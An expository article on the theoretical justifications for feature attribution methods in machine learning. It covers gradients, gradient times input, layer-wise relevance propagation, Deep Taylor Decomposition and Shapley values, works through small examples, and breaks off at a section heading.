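# What justifies an attribution method: the theoretical case for gradients, Shapley values, causal effects and surrogate models

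## What attribution methods compute and what could justify one

A trained machine-learning model turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the probability that it shows a bird, or a loan application into an estimated risk of default. An attribution method gives each piece of the input a score for its part in one output. For a photograph, the pieces are pixels or patches, and people usually view the scores as a heat map over the picture. For a loan application, the pieces are items such as income, age and existing debt, and the scores are a short list of positive and negative numbers. Developers use these scores to debug models, and a doctor might use them to see which region of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis. People can't get this information by reading the weights of a large neural network, because there are too many weights and they act together.

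Formally, an attribution method is a function. It takes a model f, an input x with n features and usually a baseline x′, and it returns one number per feature:

A(x, x′, f) = (A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ)

Here Aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to the output f(x), and the baseline is a reference input that stands for the features being absent. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the definition in this form. The output f(x) is a single number, so for a classifier with a thousand classes, one first picks the class whose score to explain.

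The definition is so broad that a function returning n random numbers would satisfy it. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't make a method's scores a measure of importance. A theoretical account of why the scores measure importance is the method's rationale, or justification.

Five families of methods are common. Gradient methods score a feature by how fast the output changes as that feature changes. One refinement, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the feature's change between the two. Relevance propagation divides the output among the neurons in the layer below, then divides their shares among the next layer down, and so on until it reaches the input. Shapley-value methods use a rule from game theory. They add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much the output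 changes when each feature is added. Surrogate methods such as LIME fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the complex model's behaviour near the input and use its coefficients as scores. Occlusion, the simplest of the five, replaces one feature, for example by putting a grey square over part of an image, and records how much the output changes.

All of this also applies to a model's internal components. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers score neurons, layers and larger subnetworks with the same techniques they apply to inputs. A neuron's activation takes the place of a pixel.

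Few models have an "off" setting for a feature that could serve as the baseline. A pixel always has some colour, and an applicant always has some age. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace the need for a baseline to how people assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They suggest a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text. Other researchers use the average input, a blurred copy of the image or the whole training set. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cover all these choices by letting the baseline be a probability distribution over inputs. A single reference input is then the case where all the probability is on one point.

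### Why theory carries so much weight

Different methods often give different scores for the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happened with six methods then in common use: LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values), the plain gradient, the gradient times the input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input). The tests covered four datasets and used models that are small by today's standards.

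One dataset had seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the model predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, had rated a defendant as high risk. When the model was a neural network, most of the fifteen pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that features ranked near the top by one method tended to be ranked near the bottom by the other. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods ranked the same word in the same position for fewer than one in ten of the top eleven positions. On images, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 across pixels, but LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored segments of the image instead of single pixels, had a correlation of about 0.90.

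On the defendants' records, the plain gradient gave results close to SmoothGrad's, and gradient times input gave results close to those of Integrated Gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure a slope. The other two multiply a slope by the feature's distance from its baseline value, so a feature with a steep slope that is close to its baseline scores high on the first pair and low on the second. At least some of the disagreement therefore arises because the methods compute different quantities, and better algorithms would not remove that part.

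Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met conflicting attributions in their own work. A second group of 25 participants had to choose between conflicting explanations and say why. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or its publication date. Those who cited theory treated it as evidence for the method, whether or not they had checked it. One participant, for example, called Integrated Gradients "more rigorous" than SmoothGrad because of "the paper and axioms".

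There is no accepted list of correct attribution scores, as Deng, Pei and colleagues note in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of the theory. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms for this reason. In every test they could think of, a bad result might have come from the attribution method, from a faulty model, or from the unnatural inputs that the test had created.

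Two attributions can conflict without either being wrong. Deng and colleagues infer from disagreement between methods that some must lack faithfulness, meaning that their scores fail to reflect what the model computes, but they note that this assumes a single faithful attribution exists. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a small case where that assumption fails. The model is x₁·x₂ and the input is (1, 1), where the output is 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half. Against the baseline (1, 0), the output again rises from 0 to 1, but only the second feature has changed, so it gets all the credit. Both attributions are correct for the comparison they make. The example does not show that most conflicts in practice are harmless in this way, and a user who has never deliberately chosen a baseline can't tell whether a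 given conflict is.

### Four kinds of justification

One way to justify an attribution method is to derive its scores by writing the model's output, exactly or approximately, as a sum with a term for each feature, and using that term as the feature's score. For example, near a given input, a smooth function is roughly its value at that input plus, for each feature, the slope times the change in that feature. Those products are natural candidates for scores. Such a derivation shows where the scores come from and what the approximation leaves out, but it doesn't explain why this particular way of writing the output should define importance.

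A uniqueness theorem starts from axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have, and proves that exactly one method has them all. Shapley proved such a theorem in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players, long before anyone applied it to machine learning. Anyone who accepts all the axioms must also accept the method, but someone who rejects even one has no such obligation. The theorem also holds only within the class of methods it considers.

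Other researchers identify the score with a causal quantity. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, from 2019, is subtitled "A causal problem". A trained model is a program, so anyone can intervene on it by setting a feature to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it, and running the model again. Deng and colleagues give the example of the average causal effect, which is the mean output with feature i set to one value minus the mean output with it set to its baseline value, while the other features vary as they do in the data. This justification gives the scores a meaning outside the theory of attribution, because people in many other fields also want to know the effects of interventions. Researchers still have to decide which intervention to make.

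Finally, the scores can be the solution to an optimisation problem. The goal is stated as a formula, and the scores are designed or proved to achieve it as well as any scores could. LIME's coefficients minimise the error of a linear approximation to the model on altered copies of the input, with closer copies weighted more heavily. Other methods look for the smallest set of features whose removal most damages the output. The justification is as good as the goal, including details that are easy to overlook, such as how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance from the input.

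A method can have several of these at once. Shapley values are the unique solution to a set of axioms, they also solve a weighted least-squares problem, and some researchers interpret them as causal effects. Deng and colleagues collect seven general formulations from the literature and find that Shapley values fit five of them. They treat fitting many formulations as a sign of theoretical soundness, but warn that it doesn't guarantee faithfulness in practice. The warning deserves more weight than the count, because two descriptions of one formula yield the same numbers. The second description strengthens the case only if there is a separate reason to want what it describes.

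### Soundness and execution

Deng and colleagues separate the question of whether an attribution method's rationale is sound from the question of whether its algorithm carries that rationale out. The rationale is sound if the quantity it describes, computed exactly, would measure importance. Many arguments about attribution go wrong by mixing these two questions. We will call the exact quantity that a method is meant to compute its target quantity, to distinguish it from the algorithm that computes or estimates it.

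Standard software computes the plain gradient to within rounding error, so anyone who finds it a poor guide to importance is objecting to the rationale for using it, not to the algorithm. A bad Shapley score is harder to diagnose because the exact values depend on the model's output for every subset of the features. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, and the pixels of even a small image have far too many to evaluate. The usual software therefore estimates the values from a sample of subsets. A strange score might mean that Shapley values are the wrong target, or only that the sample was too small. A uniqueness theorem about the exact values does not guarantee that the estimates are accurate.

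The two questions can't always be clearly separated. Deng and colleagues hold that occlusion only partly carries out the causal rationale, because it changes a feature in one fixed context (the input at hand) instead of averaging over many contexts. One could equally say that occlusion fully carries out a different causal rationale, in which the target is the feature's effect for this input, because it computes that effect exactly. Whether an algorithm computes the right quantity has no answer until someone specifies that quantity.

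### The basic axioms

Four conditions appear, under varying names, in most of the axiomatic work. The first is completeness, which game theorists call efficiency. The scores must sum to the model's output minus its output at the baseline:

A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

If the baseline is a distribution, the average output over that distribution replaces f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues defend completeness as a check that the attribution leaves nothing out. They find it clearly desirable when the output matters as a number, as when a model estimates an insurance premium from someone's credit record. The case is weaker when only the top label matters. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. For example, if a model outputs 5 for every input, no feature has any influence, so every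 score should be zero, but completeness would require the scores to sum to 5.

Linearity concerns models that are weighted sums of other models. For any models f and g and any numbers α and β,

A(x, x′, αf + βg) = α·A(x, x′, f) + β·A(x, x′, g)

If a bank averages two risk models, the scores for the average must be the average of the scores. (Bilodeau and colleagues use the word "linear" for a different condition, which applies only to models without interactions.)

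A null feature is one that the output never depends on, whatever values the other features take. The null-feature axiom gives it nothing:

if f does not vary in xᵢ, then Aᵢ(x, x′, f) = 0

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call this "dummy", and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "sensitivity(b)".

Symmetry requires equal scores for interchangeable features, and there are two versions of it. In the version for functions, features i and j are interchangeable if swapping their values never changes f:

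if f is unchanged by swapping xᵢ and xⱼ, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ = Aⱼ

The version from game theory uses only information about which features are present. It needs a value function v(S), a rule that defines the output when only the features in the set S are present. The simplest rule leaves those features at their input values and sets the others to the baseline.

if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every set S that contains neither i nor j, then Aᵢ = Aⱼ

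The game-theoretic version makes no use of what the model does at values between the baseline and the input.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that completeness and the null-feature axiom determine the scores of any model that depends on only one feature, because that feature must get the entire change in output. Adding linearity also determines the scores of any sum of such models. For 3x₁ + x₂² at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the scores must be 3 and 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider this a fault because they think the usual axioms are too restrictive, and they keep only linearity of the three. But most people would give the same scores without any axioms. The hard cases are interactions, which are parts of the output that exist only when several features are present together.

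### A rise of 1 to share

The smallest interesting case has two features:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂²

Let the input be (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, and the question is how much of this rise of 1 to attribute to each feature.

One reason to treat the two features alike is that the output is zero whenever either of them is zero, so neither raises the output alone and the whole rise depends on having both. But x₂ is squared, so starting from the input, doubling x₁ doubles the output, while doubling x₂ quadruples it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn pose the same problem with a far more lopsided model, in which one feature has the exponent 100 and the other has the exponent 1. When both features are 2 above their baseline values, the output rises by 2¹⁰¹, and they consider an equal split of that rise naive.

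Completeness requires only that the two scores sum to 1. The null-feature axiom does not apply, because the output depends on both features. The functional version of symmetry does not apply directly to f either, since swapping the values can change the output: f(2, 1) is 2 and f(1, 2) is 4. It does apply to f + g, where g(x₁, x₂) = x₁²·x₂ is f with the features swapped. This sum rises by 2 between baseline and input, so each feature must get 1. By linearity, if the first feature gets a share s of the rise in f, it gets 1 − s of the rise in g. With symmetry in this form, the axioms relate the scores for f and g but do not determine s.

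## Attribution as local response: gradients, Taylor expansion and relevance propagation

Completeness, linearity and symmetry don't determine how to split the rise of 1 in x₁·x₂² between x₁ and x₂, but these axioms use very little of the available information about a model. The model also has a slope for each feature at every input, and gradient methods and relevance propagation both build their scores from these slopes.

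The slope for feature i is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the change in output per unit change in xᵢ as that change approaches zero, with the other features held fixed. The gradient is the list of all n slopes. In the running example the slopes are x₂² and 2x₁x₂, so the gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 2). Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, and raising x₂ by 0.01 raises it by 0.0201. Raising both together raises it by 0.0303, almost exactly the sum of the separate effects.

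That near-equality is the best argument for the gradient. Interactions make attribution hard, but they become negligible when the changes are small enough. The joint effect here is about 0.0002, and it shrinks a hundredfold each time the changes shrink tenfold. At that scale every smooth model is nearly linear, and in a linear model each input's contribution is unambiguous. The gradient also needs no baseline, so nobody has to decide what an absent pixel looks like or run the model on strange inputs. One backward pass through a network, the same calculation used to train it, gives all n slopes, as well as the slopes for internal neurons.

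Some users want to know how a model responds to small changes in its inputs. For example, a loan applicant who could pay off a little debt or earn a little more wants to know how much each would lower the estimated risk. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients succeed at this kind of local task.

How much each feature contributed to the output is a different question. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives the example of a network that detects cars. Its gradient shows what makes an image "more/less a car", not what makes it a car. The example concerns sensitivity analysis, a common variant that squares each slope. In the running example, the squares are 1 and 4. They sum to 5, the squared length of the gradient, which has no particular connection to the output's value of 1.

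The problem is easier to see in linear models. Their gradient is the list of weights, as Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, and the weights are the same for every input. If a model of loan risk multiplies existing debt by a fixed weight, debt gets the same gradient score whether an applicant owes nothing or a great deal.

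### Gradient times input

The natural remedy is to multiply each slope by the amount of the feature present. In a linear model this is clearly right, because weight times value is precisely what the feature adds to the output. Taylor's theorem extends the idea to curved models. Start at the input x and use the slopes there to predict the output at the baseline x′:

f(x′) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) · (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)

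Rearranging gives

f(x) − f(x′) ≈ Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

The left side is the total that the scores must sum to under completeness, and the right side has one term per feature. If the baseline is all zeros, each term is the gradient times the input. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) states this as a theorem.

In the running example both features equal 1, so the scores are (1, 2) again. They sum to 3, although the output changed by only 1. The missing −2 is in the terms that the approximation drops. Written out in full, the expansion is

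1 = (1 + 2) − 1 − 2 + 1

where the −1 comes from the curvature in x₂ alone, and the final −2 and +1 come from the two features jointly. Gradient times input keeps only each feature's own first-order term, as *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) puts it in a common notation for many methods. So it doesn't share out the joint terms at all.

Taylor's theorem also doesn't determine where to take the slopes. Predicting forwards from the baseline is just as legitimate as predicting backwards from the input. At the baseline, (0, 0), both slopes are zero, so predicting forwards gives scores of (0, 0). The first-order expansion at the input therefore accounts for three times the actual change, while the one at the baseline accounts for none of it.

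For one important class of models the approximation is exact. Suppose that scaling the whole input by a factor t scales the output by the same factor, so that f(tx) = t·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to t and setting t to 1 gives

f(x) = Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) · xᵢ

The scores then sum to the output exactly. (Scaling the input of x₁·x₂² by t multiplies the output by t³, so the same step gives 3·f(x), which explains the earlier factor of 3.) Montavon, Samek and Müller note that deep networks of ReLU neurons have the scaling property if they have no biases. A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Gradient times input therefore satisfies completeness against a baseline of zero in a bias-free ReLU network of any depth, though many networks in use have biases.

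### Saturation

For the model min(1, x₁ + x₂), the output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). At the input, x₁ + x₂ is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change to either feature doesn't change the output. The gradient is therefore (0, 0), and so is gradient times input. Both methods give zero attribution to both features, although the output would have been 0 without them. This problem, called saturation, is common in classifiers, because a model that already assigns a probability of 99.9% to "bird" barely responds to more evidence of a bird.

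The zero is correct for small changes and even for some large ones. Setting x₁ to 0 leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so occluding either feature on its own also gives a score of zero, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1. Integrated Gradients avoids these zero scores because half of the line along which it averages the slopes lies below the cap.

In the same example, a ReLU network can also compute the function as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), with a bias of 1 inside the neuron and another outside it. Because of these biases, doubling the input no longer doubles the output, so completeness is no longer guaranteed.

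### The trouble with expanding a deep network in one step

Another way to improve on gradient times input is to pick a better reference than all zeros. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, look for a root point x̃, an input where the model's output is zero, and take the slopes there:

f(x) = Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + ε

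Here ε stands for all the higher-order terms. They give the example of a network that detects buildings, where a good root point is the same photograph with the building blurred out and the sky and trees unchanged, so that x − x̃ contains only the building. They trace this kind of decomposition to econometrics, where it generalises a method Ronald Oaxaca used to analyse the wage gap between men and women.

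Finding such a point in a real network is difficult because the search is an optimisation problem that is slow for large models and may have no reliable solution. The nearest root also often still shows the building. The journal version of the paper, *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition* (2017), cites evidence that in large networks the nearest root can be imperceptibly different from the original image. The difference x − x̃ is then a faint pattern that means nothing to a person.

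Samek and colleagues add two more reasons. A deep network's output combines local and global effects, and no single linear expansion captures both. Its gradients also tend to be "shattered", meaning they vary erratically between nearby inputs even where the output is fairly smooth. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, think the difficulty is more general. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and a first-order expansion is valid only within the piece that contains the input. In the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth, so each can be tiny.

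Even a function as simple as max(x₁, x₂) can show the instability. Its output is 1 at the nearby inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but gradient times input gives (1, 0) at the first and (0, 1) at the second. Montavon, Samek and Müller use this function to argue that nearly equivalent inputs should get nearly equivalent explanations. The reversal is hard to defend if the attribution is meant to explain what produced the output, but someone who only wants to know the effect of small changes may accept it, since those effects do switch at x₁ = x₂.

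### Relevance propagation before it had a theory

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues had already introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), avoids expanding the whole network at once by working one layer at a time. A neuron's relevance is its share of the output, and each neuron must pass on exactly as much relevance as it receives. Montavon, Samek and Müller compare this to electrical current, which neither appears nor vanishes at a junction.

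The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance R among the neurons below it in proportion to aᵢwᵢ, where aᵢ is the activation of lower neuron i and wᵢ is the weight of its connection. This is reasonable because aᵢwᵢ is what neuron i contributed to the sum in the forward pass. But Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many different algorithms could satisfy, and they say that conservation neither singles out one set of scores nor guarantees that the scores mean anything. Spreading the output evenly over all pixels conserves relevance, and so does assigning all of it to a single corner pixel.

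In practice, people chose rules that produced good heat maps. The paper on Deep Taylor Decomposition, written by five of the six LRP authors, candidly calls the choice "mainly heuristic".

### Deep Taylor Decomposition

Deep Taylor Decomposition replaces one intractable expansion of the network with a simple expansion for every neuron, which Montavon and colleagues describe as divide and conquer. Each expansion needs a root, which may be impossible to find for a whole network but can be found for one neuron with a line of algebra.

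The procedure starts by setting the relevance of the output neuron to f(x). Now take any neuron j that has already received some relevance Rⱼ. Treat Rⱼ as a function of the activations a₁, a₂, … in the layer below, and find a root point ã where that function is zero. Then expand around the root:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ ∂Rⱼ/∂aᵢ(ã) · (aᵢ − ãᵢ) + εⱼ

The term for i is the share of relevance that neuron j passes down to neuron i. The relevance Rᵢ of neuron i is the sum of the shares it receives from every neuron above it. The same step repeats layer by layer until the relevance reaches the input. If every εⱼ is zero, no relevance is lost and the scores of the input features sum to f(x).

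For a single ReLU neuron, εⱼ really is zero. Wherever the neuron is active it computes Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ + b, which is linear, so there are no higher-order terms to drop. Its roots are all the points at the edge of the active region, where this sum reaches zero. (The slope jumps at the edge, and the derivation uses the slope from the active side.) With two inputs the edge is a line, so there are infinitely many roots. To select one, start at the actual activations and move in some direction v until the sum hits zero. Substituting that point into the expansion gives

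share of neuron i = vᵢwᵢ / (Σₖ vₖwₖ) · Rⱼ

Every rule in the derivation is this formula with a different v. Moving straight towards the origin means v = a, which makes the shares proportional to aᵢwᵢ. This is the basic rule of LRP, now usually called LRP-0. The z⁺ rule moves only the inputs with positive weights. The w² rule moves along the weight vector, which is the shortest way to a root, so its shares are proportional to the squared weights.

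The neuron max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) shows how much depends on this. Its weights are 2 and −1, and its output at the input (1, 1) is 1.

| Rule | Direction v | Root point | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, −1) |
| z⁺ | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (1, 0) |
| w² | (2, −1) | (0.6, 1.2) | (0.8, 0.2) |

Each pair of scores sums to 1 and follows from an exact expansion of the same neuron, but the second feature counts against the output under LRP-0, is irrelevant under z⁺ and counts in favour of it under w².

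The three rules give x₂ different relevances because each compares the input with a different root point. LRP-0 uses (0, 0). From there to the input, x₂ rises by 1, which lowers the output by 1. The z⁺ rule uses (0.5, 1), where x₂ has the same value as at the input and so contributes nothing to the change in output. The w² rule uses (0.6, 1.2), and the fall in x₂ from 1.2 to 1 raises the output by 0.2. Each result is correct for its own comparison, just as Integrated Gradients gave two correct answers for x₁·x₂ against two baselines. But a user of Integrated Gradients picks one baseline for the whole model and can look at it, whereas Deep Taylor Decomposition has a separate root point for every neuron, and the user normally sees none of them.

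For any number s, the point (1 − s/2, 2 − s) is a root of this neuron, and expanding around it gives the scores (s, 1 − s), so the choice of root determines the scores. Sixt and Landgraf prove a related result for whole networks.

### Reasons for choosing one root over another

Montavon and colleagues narrow the choice mainly by asking that a root be a possible input to the neuron. ReLU activations can't be negative, so for hidden layers they recommend the z⁺ rule, whose roots have no negative coordinates. For a first layer that takes arbitrary real numbers, they recommend the w² rule. For pixels, which have a minimum and maximum value, they derive another rule whose roots stay within those limits. The criterion is reasonable, but it doesn't always single out one root. In the worked neuron, all three root points meet it because none has a negative coordinate.

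They also want scores that are never negative, and the three rules they recommend have this property. As they state, this assumes that the model contains no evidence against its own conclusion. The worked neuron breaks that assumption because x₂ inhibits it. The z⁺ rule therefore can't show a user which features counted against a prediction. Bach and colleagues, by contrast, wanted negative scores to mark such evidence.

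One family of LRP rules weights positive and negative contributions separately, by α and β, with α − β = 1. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives the z⁺ rule. Setting them to 2 and 1 brings back negative scores, and in the worked neuron it happens to give (2, −1) again. Samek and colleagues list a derivation from Deep Taylor Decomposition only for the first setting, but practitioners used both settings. In the 2015 comparison of heat maps, the setting without a derivation worked well on CaffeNet, an image classifier, but gave maps that were too sparse on the deeper GoogleNet. The derived rules gave similar-looking maps on both networks. Montavon and colleagues also report that the older LRP rules produced sharper maps and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the picture, and they had no explanation for this.

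### From one neuron to a deep network

So far the derivation is exact, but only because the relevance of the neuron was equal to its output. Deeper in a network, the relevance of a neuron also depends on everything above it. To apply the same algebra there, Montavon and colleagues assume that the relevance of neuron k has the form

Rₖ = aₖ · cₖ

where aₖ is its activation and cₖ is a positive number that stays constant as the activations below it vary. The neuron's relevance is then just a rescaled ReLU, and all the rules carry over. Their argument for the assumption is that aₖ affects cₖ only through sums over many other neurons, which dilute its influence. That is plausible for wide layers, but it is an approximation. They also tried training a small extra model to predict the relevance of each neuron, which avoids the assumption at the cost of more training, and got heat maps of similar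 quality.

For max(x₁, x₂), the layered approach removes the sudden reversal in scores, as intended. Montavon, Samek and Müller build the function from three hidden neurons, which compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂ (or zero where these are negative), and an output neuron that takes half their sum. The z⁺ rule then gives scores of 0.505 and 0.495 at (1, 0.99), and 0.495 and 0.505 at (0.99, 1).

Montavon and colleagues also tested the approach on pairs of handwritten digits side by side. They trained a network to output 100 if one of the digits was 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The other digit was always a distractor between 4 and 9. Sensitivity analysis assigned some relevance to the blank border of the image. A one-step Taylor expansion around a nearby point, where the output had fallen below a tenth of its value, lost a large part of the total relevance. Deep Taylor Decomposition preserved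 the total and assigned most of it to the correct digit. Its rules guarantee that the total is preserved, so this isn't evidence that the scores are right. The one-step expansion's losses are more informative, because they show that the higher-order terms it ignores were large in a network with only two layers of ReLU neurons.

Working layer by layer does not by itself change the scores, though. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input, as several groups have proved. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains why. LRP-0 amounts to ordinary backpropagation, except that at each neuron it replaces the slope of the activation function σ at z, the neuron's weighted sum, with the ratio σ(z)/z. Both are 1 for an active ReLU neuron and 0 for an inactive one, so the replacement changes nothing.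 Expanding every neuron around the origin therefore gives the same result as gradient times input, including the shattered gradients. Samek and colleagues accept this and advise using LRP-0 only in the top few layers.

With other activation functions, the alteration changes the scores and helps with saturation. For example, tanh levels off at 1, so at z = 3 its slope is only about 0.01, but tanh(3)/3 is about 0.33. The ratio is larger because it is the average slope between 0 and z, which includes the rise before the plateau. The ratio also helps with min(1, x₁ + x₂) if a single neuron computes it with min(1, z) as its activation function. At (1, 1) the ratio is 1/2 and the scores are (0.5, 0.5). But if the network computes the same function as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), the ReLU neuron is inactive at that point, all the relevance goes to the constant 1, and both features score zero. The scores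 from relevance propagation therefore depend on the network as well as the function it computes. For the same reason, the method can't be applied to x₁·x₂² until someone builds a network that computes it.

### How the derivation became the theory of LRP

The connection to Taylor's theorem changed how people described LRP. Samek and colleagues write that its rules no longer look heuristic once each one corresponds to a choice of reference point. They extend the correspondence to rules that came from practice, such as LRP-ε, which adds a small number ε to the denominator to keep the shares from becoming very large when contributions nearly cancel. In the worked neuron with ε = 0.25, the scores shrink from (2, −1) to (1.6, −0.8). These are the scores from an expansion around (0.2, 0.2), which is closer to the input than the origin is. The neuron outputs 0.2 at that point, and the scores leave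 out this part of the total.

LRP's derivation requires biases to be zero or negative, so that a neuron is off when all its inputs are. Montavon, Samek and Müller recommend training networks with this restriction so that LRP matches its theory more closely. Users of LRP came to cite the theory as a reason to trust the method. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview that lists among LRP's advantages its "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method".

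The derivation turns each rule into a comparison between the actual activations and a definite alternative, so a user can ask whether that alternative is sensible. This is more than LRP had in 2015. But the derivation doesn't determine which comparison to make, and practitioners now mix several in one network: LRP-0 near the output, LRP-ε below it, a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers, and the bounded rule at the pixels. Sixt and Landgraf found that a 2019 guide to LRP, by some of its inventors, ends by advising practitioners to inspect their network's layers and then ask the person receiving the explanation which kind is easiest to understand.

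## Attribution as fair division: Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

Relevance propagation began as a procedure for calculating scores, and its theory came later. Game theorists working on a similar problem started with the conditions that any fair division of a joint gain should meet, then worked out which divisions meet them all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both grew out of this work. On this view, a model's features are the players in a game, its output is the payout, and each feature's score is its fair share of that payout.

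### Shapley's rule

A cooperative game has a set N of n players and a value function v, where v(S) is the amount the group S could earn without the others. An empty group earns nothing. The problem is how to divide v(N), the amount all the players earn together, among them. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) describes Shapley's aim as a fair and unique division that takes into account what every possible group could earn.

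*The Shapley value*, a lecture on cooperative games, gives an example with three players. None can earn anything alone. Players 1 and 2 can earn 90 together, players 1 and 3 can earn 80, players 2 and 3 can earn 70, and all three can earn 120. One simple rule is to let the players join one at a time and pay each the amount they add to the total. If they join in the order 1, 2, 3, they get 0, 90 and 30. If they join in the order 3, 2, 1, player 3 gets 0, player 2 gets 70 and player 1 gets 50. The payments always sum to 120, but they depend on the order, and no player has a special right to any place in it. Shapley's rule averages the payments over all six orders, which gives the three players 45, 40 and 35.

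For any number of players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i. The second bracket is what player i adds to the group S. The first is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: they can arrive in |S|! orders, and the players after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders.

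Shapley justified averaging over orders by proving that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. Three of them correspond to basic axioms for attribution: efficiency (completeness), symmetry in its game-theoretic form, and a payment of zero for any null player, who adds nothing to any group. The fourth is additivity, a special case of linearity. If the same people play two games, each person's payment for the combined game must equal the sum of their payments for the separate games.

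### Why only one rule survives

The proof uses unanimity games, in which a coalition earns 1 if it includes every member of a chosen group T and 0 otherwise. In such a game the first three conditions determine every payment. Players outside T never change the earnings, so they are null and get 0. Players inside T are interchangeable, because nothing is earned until all of them are present, so they get equal amounts. By efficiency these amounts sum to 1, so each member of T gets 1/|T|. The same reasoning applies if the coalition earns some amount other than 1.

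Every game can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, because there is one unanimity game for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups and none of them is a combination of the others. By additivity, each player's payment in the whole game must be the sum of their payments in the weighted unanimity games. At most one rule can therefore meet the four conditions, and it is easy to check that Shapley's does.

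In the three-player example, the weights are 90, 80 and 70 for the three pairs and −120 for the full group. The last weight is negative because the pairs' earnings sum to 240 but the group earns only 120. Player 1 gets half of 90, half of 80 and a third of −120, which is 45 + 40 − 40 = 45, the same as the average over orders.

The proof depends mostly on additivity, which is the hardest of the four conditions to defend. Serrano says it has the least normative content and mainly keeps the calculation simple. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows what can happen without it. An alternative rule gives null players nothing and divides the total equally among the other players. This rule meets the other three conditions, but for the model 9x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, it gives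 both features a score of 5. Requiring additivity as well rules this out and gives scores of 9 and 1.

Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, makes additivity more appealing by replacing the sum of two games with their average. If a coin toss will decide which game is played, each player's prospects before the toss are the average of their prospects in the two games. The equivalent for models is an ensemble that averages their outputs. One objection raised in the lecture is that combining two games might change how the players behave. Features don't choose how to act, so additivity is arguably easier to accept for models than for people.

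The other way is to drop additivity. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that both additivity and the null-player condition can be replaced by the single requirement that a player's share depend only on what that player adds to each group. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this again leaves only the Shapley value. Serrano points out that paying people for what they add has a long tradition in economics, so Young's version starts from a principle that many people already hold.

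### From payouts to predictions

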